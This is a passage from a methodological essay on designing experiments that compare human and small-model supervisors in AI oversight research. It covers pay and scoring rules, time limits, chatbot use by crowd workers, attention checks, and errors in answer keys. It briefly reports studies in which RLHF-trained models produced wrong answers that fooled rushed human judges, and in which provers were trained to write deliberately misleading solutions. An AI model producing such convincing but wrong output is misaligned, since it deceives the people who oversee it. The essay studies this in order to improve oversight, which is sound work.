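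When no small model performs like the people, it makes sense to match the gap between each supervisor's accuracy and its student's ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, the non-experts, at 62%, have a gap of 28 points. A small model at 55% would have the same gap with a student whose ceiling was 83%. Matching the gap preserves the analogy behind weak-to-strong research, but the students differ, and that may cause a difference in results. When both supervisors train the same student, matching their accuracy also matches the gap.

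Agreement on individual questions is the hardest criterion to meet. Researchers can take several models with about the right accuracy and choose the one whose error consistency with people is highest, ideally close to the consistency between two groups of people. They then have to measure agreement again on the main questions, because the highest score among many candidates will be partly due to luck. Agreement can also depend on the method. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that models without personas agreed with people more often after debate than after consultancy.

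### Two supervisors who both score 60%

Suppose 250 of the 500 questions have a popular misconception as the wrong answer, and the other 250 are calculations whose wrong answer comes from a common slip. People usually fall for the misconceptions, and the small model usually makes the slips. The debates explain the misconceptions well enough to raise people's accuracy on those questions to 80%, but they don't help either people or the model with the calculations.

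| Supervisor | Misconceptions | Calculations | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, question alone | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Small model, question alone | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| People, after debate | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Small model, after debate | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The two supervisors are equally accurate without help, but debate raises people's accuracy by 25 points and doesn't improve the model's. A researcher who tested only the model would abandon a method that works well for people.

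Training students on the unaided labels might not reveal the problem. If each student learned the answer its supervisor usually gave to each type of question, the one supervised by people would get the calculations right and the misconceptions wrong, and the one supervised by the model would do the reverse. Both would score about 50%, despite failing on opposite halves of the test.

The development questions would reveal the mismatch. The model is right on 90% of the questions that people find hard, so pairing by how hard questions are for people would rule the model out. Checking agreement would also rule it out, because people and the model are both right or both wrong on only 34% of questions, compared with the 52% expected if their errors were independent. These figures give an error consistency of about −0.38.

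### Practice and correct answers

The small supervisor in the OpenAI design has trained on correct labels, while human recruits usually start with only instructions. To remove this difference, researchers can let people practise with feedback or give the model only a prompt.

People and models may not improve equally when both are given correct answers. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, but average accuracy with the model's help rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the model's own accuracy on exam questions from 57.2% to 61.9%. The questions covered so many subjects that learning the answer to one did little to help people with the next, whereas the examples may have shown the model how to approach the task.

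| People | Small model | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Prompt only | Whether an unprepared model predicts unprepared people |
| Feedback on 100 practice questions | Training on the same 100 questions | Whether both respond alike to the same preparation |
| Instructions only | Training on thousands of correct answers | How well the usual small supervisor predicts ordinary recruits |

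Comparing ordinary recruits with a fully trained model is the most direct check on published training experiments, because those experiments use fully trained models. If the results differ, testing a prompt-only copy of the model would help show whether its training caused the difference. Even that copy has had some relevant training because, as Bowman and colleagues point out, multiple-choice questions are fairly common in the web text that models learn from.

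Feedback also makes the experiment less like the real problem, in which nobody has the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues planned to let later participants practise on a different task from the one being tested. In the hypothetical study, people and the model could both practise on debates about unrelated subjects, to learn to judge arguments without learning the test material.

### Personas and the need for several models

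When every available model knows more than the recruits, it is usually better to change the questions, for example by asking about a text that neither supervisor can see, than to lower a model's score with a persona or a false belief. The earlier debate studies showed that lowering the score this way can bring a model's average close to people's without making the model revise its answers as they do. A false belief also differs from ignorance, because someone who doesn't know the answer to a two-choice question will guess right half the time, while a model that faithfully follows a false belief will be wrong on every question the belief affects. If researchers use a persona, they should choose it using development questions and keep the model without a persona in the study for comparison.

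A result from one small model may not hold for others. In the science study by Carro and colleagues, debate appeared to help or harm depending on the model, and mixing models also changed the effect of group discussion. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Panels of seven drawn from five different models, with varied personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.0% before and 62.2% after. None of the five models was small, but small models may differ from one another just as much.

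The hypothetical study should therefore use small models from several developers, some slightly more accurate than the unaided recruits and some slightly less, and publish a separate result for each. The number of models needed is a question of sample size. If debate adds 16 points for people and 5, 14, −3, 9 and 18 points for five models, the average of about 9 is a poor description of small models. A researcher who tested only one of them could have concluded that debate helps small models more than people, helps them less, or makes them worse, depending on the model chosen.

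## How should pay, time limits and outside help be handled?

People judge less carefully when nothing depends on being right, and less accurately when they are rushed or tired. Some also ask a chatbot for help. Pay and tiredness don't affect a small model, so researchers can't give both kinds of supervisor identical working conditions. They have to choose conditions for people that resemble those of the supervision they want to predict, then measure how much the results depend on that choice.

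### What each way of paying rewards

Under flat pay, a person earns the same for any answer. If they are paid per question, the easiest way to earn more per hour is to rush.

A bonus for each correct answer gives people a reason to read carefully. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people who judged answers to reading questions earned $3 when they were right and $1.50 when they were wrong. Going from guessing to 80% accuracy would raise their expected pay from $2.25 to $2.70 per question. But this bonus depends only on the choice. Someone who is 55% sure earns the same for a correct choice as someone who is 95% sure, so neither has a reason to report their confidence truthfully.

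Paying for confidence can distort it. For judgements of computer programs, the same researchers paid by confidence as well as accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay for someone with no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 |

Someone who wants the most money should always claim to be certain, even when guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they were trying to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn against treating the answers as true probabilities.

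A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The best-known is the quadratic rule. A person reports a probability r that answer A is correct, and M is the largest possible bonus:

bonus if A is correct = M × (1 − (1 − r)²)

bonus if B is correct = M × (1 − r²)

If the person really believes that A has probability p, the expected bonus is p times the first line plus (1 − p) times the second. This simplifies to

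expected bonus = M × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²)

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r equals p and reduces the bonus otherwise, so people earn the most by reporting honestly. The table assumes a $1 maximum and a person who is 70% sure of A.

| Reported probability of A | Bonus if A is correct | Bonus if B is correct | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
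| 60% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.78 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

The rule has two weaknesses. It pays little for effort, because someone who reads nothing and always reports 50% gets 75 cents, only 4 cents less than the honest reader expects. A plain $1 bonus for correct answers would pay that reader 20 cents more than someone who guesses. The proof also assumes that people care only about average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk will report something closer to 50%, where the bonus is the same whichever answer is correct.

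If the hypothetical study uses only people's choices as labels, a bonus for correct answers is enough. If it also uses their confidence to weight or filter labels, the quadratic rule is better, and the researchers should explain plainly that people earn the most by reporting their confidence honestly. Either way, the researchers should pay the bonus at the end, because a payment after each question would reveal the correct answer. They should also use the same scheme with and without the debate.

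Readers also need to know the pay scheme, which researchers have often left out. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review of machine-learning papers that used Twitter data. Of the papers with a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were, but none reported what crowd workers had earned.

### What corresponds to pay for a model

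A model earns no pay, so the closest counterpart is its training objective. The usual training loss for a classifier is a proper scoring rule, since the model scores best on average by giving each answer its true probability. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers is more like the plain bonus. Both kinds of training end before a small supervisor labels anything, whereas a bonus affects people while they work.

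Researchers can put the payment rule in the model's prompt so that people and the model get the same instructions. Any effect on the model comes from the wording and could go in either direction. Running the small model with and without the rule takes little compute and shows whether it matters. The effect of motivation on people is harder to test, but researchers could randomly assign some recruits to flat pay. If debate adds 16 points with a bonus and 9 without one, the human result that the small model is supposed to predict depends on whether the study pays a bonus.

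### Two experiments with short time limits

A time limit is a convenient way to turn a capable person into a weak supervisor. Two experiments from 2024 used short limits. The models they used are now old, but their procedures for human participants are still useful examples.

Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They used 250 questions for each task and compared outputs before and after RLHF. RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows how often people accepted incorrect outputs.

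| Task | Limit | People | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 3 minutes | 35 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 3 minutes | 35 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 10 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. People used the full three minutes and could have checked only part of an argument against the text. The experiment therefore shows what convinces people who can't check everything. It had no group with more time, so it can't show how many of these errors came from the three-minute limit.

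The training half of the experiment has a more serious problem. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code. They found that the reward model never saw the passage, and that the trained model saw a version so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. A model in that position can gain reward only by sounding right. When they fixed this in one of the three settings and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the human study. People in the original experiment did accept more of the wrong outputs, but that is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs.

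*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a much shorter limit. Its 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each, on whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They were paid for completing the work and did not learn whether they had judged correctly.

The experiment is directly relevant to the proxy claim. When the researchers trained a large model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge. In another version, they also trained it to convince a much smaller model, which was learning to tell correct solutions from deliberately misleading ones. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the large model's honest solutions. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training aimed at a small model also helped people.

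This is some evidence for the weakest version of the proxy claim, at least for school mathematics. But people had 45 seconds, while the verifier had no comparable limit. With ten minutes and a pencil, many people could have solved the problems themselves, so clearer solutions might have made little difference.

### How a short limit changes the errors

Rushed people may also make different mistakes from people who lack knowledge. If the debates in the hypothetical study take three minutes to read and people get one minute, many will read little beyond the opening statement and choose the side that spoke first. Because the order of the sides is random, these errors fall almost at random across questions and have little effect on what a student learns. A researcher who used a short time limit to imitate a lack of knowledge would then be too optimistic about the student.

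The opposite is possible too. Rushed people may stop weighing the arguments and pick whichever answer sounds more plausible, a pattern that a student can easily copy. Researchers can find out which happens by giving some people a short limit and others a long one on the same questions, then measuring error consistency between the two groups.

### Minutes and tokens

For a model, the nearest equivalent of a time limit is a limit on *reasoning tokens*, the text it writes to work through a problem before it answers. Nobody can say in advance how many tokens equal a minute. A person spends minutes on both reading and thinking, while a model takes in the whole transcript whatever its reasoning limit is. The time a model takes to write 500 tokens also depends on the hardware, which doesn't affect how well it judges. People and models may also use a larger allowance differently, since a person might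 reread a doubtful passage while a small model might repeat itself or abandon a correct answer.

Researchers should therefore test several limits for each kind of supervisor and publish all the results. The numbers below are invented. The running example is in the last row for people and the middle row for the model.

| Supervisor and limit | Question alone | After the debate | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
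| People, 1 minute | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| People, 3 minutes | 62% | 74% | +12 points |
| People, 10 minutes | 62% | 78% | +16 points |
| Small model, no reasoning | 54% | 56% | +2 points |
| Small model, 500 tokens | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| Small model, 5,000 tokens | 55% | 61% | +6 points |

The full table shows that debate helps both people and the model at every limit, that people gain more as they get more time, and that the model has almost stopped improving by 500 tokens. A researcher who tested only one limit for each could miss this pattern. Giving people one minute and the model 5,000 tokens would show debate helping both equally, while giving people ten minutes and the model no reasoning would show effects of 16 points for people and 2 for the model.

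Each person should have only one time limit, assigned at random. The researchers should also record how long people take, because a ten-minute limit has almost no effect if nearly everyone finishes in four minutes. People and models should follow the same rule when they reach their limit. Kirchner and colleagues told people who ran out of time to make their best guess from what they had read, so a model that reaches its limit should also have to answer at once.

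### Learning and fatigue over a session

As people work, they learn what misleading arguments look like, and they get tired. A model that starts each question with an empty conversation does neither, so the order of the questions can affect only the human results.

In an earlier pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, ten people judged solutions from successive rounds of training in order, over about a month. Their accuracy on the misleading solutions fell from round to round. The solutions may have become subtler, but the people may also have grown tired or careless, and the researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed. In the main study, they randomized the assignment of solutions and limited each person to four hours.

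In the hypothetical study, each person should get questions with and without debates in a random order, and never the same question twice. The researchers can then compare accuracy in the first and last thirds of each session to see whether it changes. Carro and colleagues avoided changes during a session by having each person judge a single debate, but this meant they couldn't see whether people improve with practice, as trained raters might.

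### People who ask a chatbot

Outside help particularly threatens a matched experiment because some of the labels recorded as human then come from a model. Suppose participants in the hypothetical study get a fifth of their answers from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time with or without the debate. Their apparent accuracy would rise from 62% to 66.6% unaided and from 78% to 79.4% after the debate, so the method effect would shrink from 16 points to 12.8. Their errors would also look more like a model's, which would make the proxy claim seem better supported than it is.

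Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI to do their tasks vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, and *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) studied 168 workers on Prolific. Both asked workers to summarize research abstracts and used software to detect machine-written text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a five-minute survey to about 50 people on each site and checked whether they copied and pasted or admitted using AI.

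| Source | Date of the data | Site | Estimated share using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | July 2023 | Prolific | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 83.7% |

The tasks and detection methods differed, so the fall on Prolific isn't a trend. The 8% is also only four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The difference between the two sites is far too large to be due to chance.

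These figures may not apply to a study of two-choice questions. Xu and Malkin counted only people who seemed to have used AI to write free-text answers. Someone who reads a chatbot's advice and clicks "A" leaves no pasted text. Xu and Malkin also collected their data before AI agents that can fill in a whole survey through a web browser were generally available. In their own trials, such agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but behaviour varied between agents.

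The usual remedies have limits:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** None of 50 people on Prolific appeared to use it after such a request, compared with four of 50 without one, a difference that could be chance.
- **Asking afterwards.** Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested it.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.
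- **Removing people who finish quickly.** Suspected users took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect that a minimum time would catch them.
- **Counting switches to other browser windows.** Suspected users switched more often, but so did many other people, and the count missed some suspected users.

A request not to use AI is still worth including because it takes almost no effort. The hypothetical study could also ask for a typed reason with some answers and, with participants' consent, record keystrokes. The best check would be to have a smaller group answer the same questions under observation, without access to other tools. If accuracy and the method effect are similar in both groups, chatbot use probably had little influence on the online results.

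A bonus for correct answers makes this problem worse because it also rewards people who get the answer from a chatbot. A researcher who can't control outside help may get more informative labels with lower bonuses, even if people try less hard.

### Pay and exclusions in one study

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific for their science-debate study. All spoke English as a first language and had an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. The researchers told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or other sources. Average pay varied between conditions.

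| Condition | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | £11.48 |
| Debate, then a question on the same subject | £16.93 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | £19.63 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | £17.50 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | £10.40 |

The researchers changed the pay rates as they learned how long the tasks took. They also changed them to get people to turn up on time for group sessions, and gave some people bonuses. As a result, people in the main debate condition earned 47% more per hour than people in the consultancy condition. The higher pay may have made them try harder, which would explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy. They may also have earned more per hour because they finished faster. Comparing answers from before and after a debate is safer, because the same people gave both at the same pay. In a new study,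 researchers could run a short pilot to learn how long each method takes, then set one hourly rate before they start.

The researchers excluded about 27% of the roughly 690 responses, leaving 507. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished quickly. They also removed some people at random, regardless of the quality of their answers, to keep the numbers with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

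The attention check came after the debate or consultancy and asked about an uncontroversial point from the same subject. It probably removed people who had skipped the text, so the results come from attentive participants. A company's raters may include some who skip the text.

### When researchers drop people but keep every model answer

Models skip or ignore text too. In the science-debate study, the smallest model's answers depended mostly on the order of the arguments, but the results still included them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published percentages imply 190 answers out of a possible 200, so 5% were lost, compared with 27% for people.

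This can bias a comparison. For example, suppose that in the hypothetical study one person in five guesses without reading the debate, while the rest are right 85% of the time, which gives the overall 78%. Suppose the small model also fails an attention check on a fifth of the debates and is right on half of those.

| Answers kept after the debate | People | Small model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
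| All | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| Only people have to pass the check | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Both have to pass the check | 85% | 62.5% | 22.5 points |

Checking only the people for attention adds seven points to their lead. Attention checks can also inflate the measured effect of debate. If the same fifth of people guess on the unaided questions, the other four fifths must be right 65% of the time to give the overall 62%. Debate then raises accuracy by 16 points across the whole group and by 20 among attentive people. But if the researchers remove inattentive people only from the debate condition, where there is a text to ask about, they will compare attentive people's 85% with the whole group's unaided 62% and report a gain of 23 points.

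Exclusions based on accuracy are even riskier. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the passage questions and kept 35, dropping those who did badly in training, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. Blind agreement is one of the errors the experiment was designed to measure, so ordinary raters might accept even more wrong answers than the raters in the published results did. For the program task, they kept 10 of 20 people after removing those who were careless or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's.

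Kirchner and colleagues dropped four people whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from chance. These people may have been clicking at random, or they may have been trying but found the task too hard. Gemma-3-4B scored 47.5% after the debates in the science-debate study, so the same rule would have removed it, along with the most striking case of debate appearing to harm a small model.

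The safest procedure is to test people's attention before assigning them to a method, so that failing can't depend on the method, and to keep everyone assigned in the main analysis. A second analysis can apply the same rule to people and the small model, asking both the same attention question after each debate. An unreadable answer from a model or a missing answer from a person should count as half right, the score expected from guessing. The researchers should also publish how many people and model answers they dropped under each method, and why.

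## How can the correct answers be established?

A matched experiment needs questions that are too hard for the supervisors, but the researchers must know the answers to score anyone. These needs conflict because specialists are often unsure about the questions that most people can't answer. Researchers have four main ways to establish the answers: they can hide a text that contains the answer, rely on experts, have a program check the answer, or wait for events to settle it. Each method puts the supervisors at a different disadvantage, and some of these disadvantages are closer than others to the one people would face in supervising a system more capable than any person.

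### A passage that the supervisor can't read

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took the hidden stories for their debates from *QuALITY*, a public dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built as follows.

1. Two writers each read a passage of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten four-option questions about it. Most of the writers had degrees or work experience in literature or teaching.
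2. Five crowd workers answered each question after seeing the passage for only 40 seconds. If most of them were wrong, the question counted as hard.
3. Three or five other workers read the whole passage, answered the question and said whether it had a single best answer.
4. The researchers took the majority vote of the writer and these careful readers as the key. They dropped questions that had no majority or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

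They kept 88% of the questions, about half of them hard. Each question cost $9.10, including the cost of the ones they dropped.

The answer key is less certain for hard questions. The majority vote of three new readers matched the key on 97.0% of easy questions but only 89.1% of hard ones, so either the key or the new readers were wrong on about one hard question in nine. Both debate studies used only questions on which every careful reader had agreed. Even on these questions, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, who had studied the stories to argue about them, rated the keyed answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%.

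Hiding a passage from supervisors weakens them by withholding information. This suits a matched experiment because people and the small model both start close to chance, whatever else they know. It also makes debates work, because a long story contains quotations that seem to support either side. When Khan and colleagues tried general-knowledge questions instead, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded.

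Hiding the passage from the supervisor creates only a narrow kind of weakness. Kenton and colleagues argue that very capable systems will probably also exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should include those gaps too. A future supervisor may have every relevant document and still not understand them. A hidden passage better represents cases where an AI system has read far more than anyone has time to read.

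In a training study, the student must be able to read the passage even though its supervisor can't. Otherwise the student can only learn which answers sound right, and the ceiling will also be close to chance.

### Questions that experts write and check

GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, relies on expertise instead. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes how Rein and colleagues created and checked it. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists who had or were studying for PhDs in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after leaving out mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average.

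If those non-experts knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 12% of the answers. With two options instead of four, they would score about 56%, so a debate could still raise their score a lot.

Many researchers use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. In a matched experiment, this selection is unfair to people because it removes questions that laypeople can answer but not questions that a small model can answer. This lowers the human score without necessarily lowering the model's. QuALITY's hard subset has a milder form of the same problem, since its questions were also chosen based on people's failures. Researchers can avoid this by selecting questions without using anyone's answers, or by using the answers of both a separate group of people and a small model that isn't in the study.

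Two checks suggest that GPQA Diamond has few wrong answer keys. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions for oversight research, 20 specialists reviewed the questions again, and the researchers marked 7 of the 198 as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the original authors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers and flagged 6 of 165 questions. On the flagged questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on the same option, which the key marks as wrong. The key may be wrong, or the stronger models may all have chosen a wrong answer that an expert had deliberately made tempting.

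The correct answers become more doubtful as questions get harder. Reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of exceptionally difficult questions, estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Removing every disputed question makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the questions most like those future supervisors will face.

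Of the four methods, this one comes closest to the real problem, because the supervisor can read everything and still be unable to follow it. But the debaters must know more than the supervisor. Khan and colleagues also tried GPQA with GPT-4, which got less than 40% of the questions right, and found that it didn't know enough to argue persuasively. Later models do much better, so the method is more practical now. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem another way, by giving the debaters, but not the judge, an article explaining the answer.

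Experts can also create an answer key by planting mistakes. In *FindTheFlaws*, specialists edited wrong solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool someone with little scientific training. Supervisors then judge whether a solution is sound, and the researchers know the answer because an expert put the error there.

### Answers that a program can check

For some mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues included school mathematics problems and artificial logic puzzles, for which software produces the correct chain of reasoning and then alters it to make the wrong one. The answer key for the puzzles is therefore as reliable as the software, and researchers can generate new puzzles as needed.

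Automatic checks can also be wrong. A test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so a faulty program may pass it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes graders that reject "4.00" because the key says "4". If people and models write numbers differently, such a grader will favour one group. The hypothetical study avoids this formatting problem because its supervisors choose between two answers.

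Supervisors are weak on these tasks because they lack skill or time. Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to check the solution line by line, so another ten minutes may remove the weakness. The tasks are therefore a reasonable model of reviewing a program too long to read, but a poor model of judging something that nobody can check. A more basic limitation is that nobody needs a weak supervisor if a program can check the work, so the results matter only if they also hold for tasks that a program can't check.

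Debate may do little to establish the correct answers. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

### Outcomes that become known later

Researchers can also ask about the future, such as whether a court will overturn a ruling or whether another team will replicate an experiment's result. Nobody knows the answer when the supervisors choose, and no model can have memorized it. In that respect, forecasting resembles the real problem more closely than the other methods do. But a stronger model may not know much more than the supervisor, because much of the uncertainty is in the events themselves.

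That uncertainty also lowers the highest accuracy any forecaster can expect to reach. Suppose the best possible forecaster gives one outcome a 70% chance on every question. That forecaster will be right only 70% of the time, so if people score 60%, the gap between them is only 10 points, which makes PGR unstable.

People and the small model have to answer on the same day, before the event. Using past events would be quicker and would work for a model whose training data ended before they happened, but people might remember the outcomes.

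| Method | Example | What supervisors lack | Closest real problem | Main weakness of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | QuALITY | Information | A system that has read more than anyone can | Readers may share a misreading |
| Expert questions | GPQA | Knowledge and training | A system that understands what its supervisor can't | Experts disagree on the hardest questions |
| Program check | Mathematics, code, logic puzzles | Skill or time | Work too long to review | Tests miss some errors |
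| Later outcome | Court rulings | Knowledge of the future | Claims that nobody can check yet | Luck decides many outcomes |

### What errors in the key do to the results

An error in the key can either shrink the differences between scores or reverse them, depending on which questions it affects.

Suppose first that the key is wrong on a random 10% of two-choice questions. Someone who gives the right answer to one of these loses a mark, and someone who gives the wrong answer gains one:

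measured accuracy = 0.9 × true accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − true accuracy)

True accuracies of 60%, 78% and 90% for the supervisor, student and ceiling become 58%, 72.4% and 82%. Every difference shrinks by a fifth, so PGR, which is the ratio of two differences, stays at 0.6. The effect of debate on people in the hypothetical study would fall from 16 points to 12.8, which is harder to detect but still in the right direction.

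Now suppose that the 10% of the key's answers that are wrong match the human supervisors' wrong answers, and that the student and the ceiling model get all of those questions right. The human supervisors' measured accuracy is then ten points too high, while the student's and the ceiling model's are each ten points too low.

| Key | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60% | 78% | 90% | 0.6 |
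| 10% wrong at random | 58% | 72.4% | 82% | 0.6 |
| 10% wrong in the same way as people | 70% | 68% | 80% | −0.2 |

The student has really closed six tenths of the gap, but it now appears to do worse than its supervisors. If the supervisor were instead a small model with the same true accuracy, and it were right on 60% of both the affected questions and the rest, its measured accuracy would be 58%. If its student also had a true accuracy of 78% and got all the affected questions right, the student's measured accuracy would be 68% and its PGR 0.45. The researchers would report a large difference between human and model supervision that was caused entirely by the answer key.

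*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' stated reasoning reflects how they reached their answers, argues that errors in an answer key don't affect comparisons between models that answer the same questions. This argument assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets which questions wrong, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a matched experiment. The study's own results are little affected because its main measure doesn't depend on the key.

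Answer keys made by people are especially at risk of bias. Chew and colleagues give the example of "a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. A vote among several readers corrects one person's careless mistakes, but not a misreading that most of them share. When crowd workers make the key and similar crowd workers supervise, the key will tend to favour people. When a reward model scores the answers, as in the preference studies, the bias may favour the small model.

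One check is not enough to find every error. An expert who reviewed questions flagged by the method in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* found 16 invalid ones that earlier revisions had missed. The way researchers choose questions for review can also create bias. If they review only those on which the strongest model disagrees with the key, they will correct the errors that lower models' scores but leave those that lower people's.

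In the hypothetical study, specialists could review a random 100 of the 500 questions, plus every question on which most of the people, the small model or the ceiling model disagree with the key. The specialists shouldn't know the keyed answer or who chose what. The random sample gives an estimate of the key's error rate, and reviewing the disputed questions makes the specialists more likely to find the errors that matter.

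### Questions the model has already seen

A model's training data may include the questions or the texts they are based on. People usually haven't seen either, so this problem, called *contamination*, affects only the model's results. Suppose the small model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its accuracy would rise from 55% to 64% unaided and from 60% to 68% after the debate. The method effect would fall from 5 points to 4, and people's lead after the debate would fall from 18 points to 10.

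Researchers can look for contamination in several ways, none of them conclusive. For *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, annotators searched for each question on four search engines and marked it as contaminated if the exact wording appeared on any web page. This method misses paraphrases and cases in which a model learned the fact without seeing the question. The toolkit also checks for a separate flaw, items that a model can answer by a shortcut, by showing the model the answer options without the question.

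When the passage is hidden, a judge's unaided accuracy helps test whether it already knows the answers. The model judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did no better than guessing without the story, so they couldn't recall the answers from the questions alone. Still, the stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4 had trained on them. A model that can't recall a story from a question might recognize it once a debater quotes a paragraph, and would then judge partly from memory. Measuring unaided accuracy can't detect this, but researchers could test for it by giving the model the quotations without the arguments and asking how the story continues.

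Newer models are more likely to have seen QuALITY's answers in training, because most of its questions have been public with their answers since 2021. The surest remedy is to write new questions about unpublished texts and keep them private until the study ends. At the 2021 price, 1,000 new questions would cost about $9,100, excluding the texts, and about 500 of them would be hard. A cheaper check is to write 50 or 100 new questions of the same kind and compare the small model's accuracy on the old and new sets. If it does much better on the old questions while people do equally well on both, contamination is the likely reason.

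A study with people can also run short of questions. A person who has judged one debate about a story knows part of the plot, so Khan and colleagues used each story only once with their human judges. This left them 200 usable questions for all their experiments. A study that recruits hundreds of people for a few questions each can use several questions per story, as long as nobody sees the same story twice.

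### How one study wrote its own questions

Carro and colleagues wrote the 100 pairs of statements for the science-debate study themselves. They took each true statement from a source they considered reliable, such as NASA's material on planets outside the solar system. They wrote a false one of similar length and detail that fitted the general belief that the technology or discovery didn't exist. They acknowledge that no specialist checked the statements.

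The question about American policy on supersonic aircraft shows why that matters. The answer marked correct is the 1970s ban on passenger flights, but the 1973 rule banned civil supersonic flight only over land, and Concorde carried passengers to Washington and New York later in the decade. The "false" answer, abandoned research, is partly true, because Congress funded a supersonic airliner and cancelled the project in 1971. Someone who knows this history could reasonably choose the answer marked wrong.

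Other false statements may be too easy to reject. One is that NASA designed the James Webb Space Telescope in 2023, although the telescope launched in 2021. A judge who notices the date can choose correctly without learning anything from the debate.

The questions also have a pattern that would spoil a training study. In all ten topics, the true general belief is that the achievement is real or under way, and the false one is that it isn't. Each person judged only one debate, so they couldn't notice this. But a student trained on labels for many of these questions could learn to choose whichever statement treats the technology as more advanced, and would score well without knowing the science. Researchers can prevent this by including an equal number of topics where the sceptical answer is correct, such as technologies that companies have announced but not built.

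Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics so that judges would have to learn from the debate. This works with people, but the models' high starting scores suggest that a model's training text can cover a topic well even if few laypeople follow it. Experimenters therefore have to test separately whether a question is hard enough for people and for the small model.

### Tasks with no agreed answer

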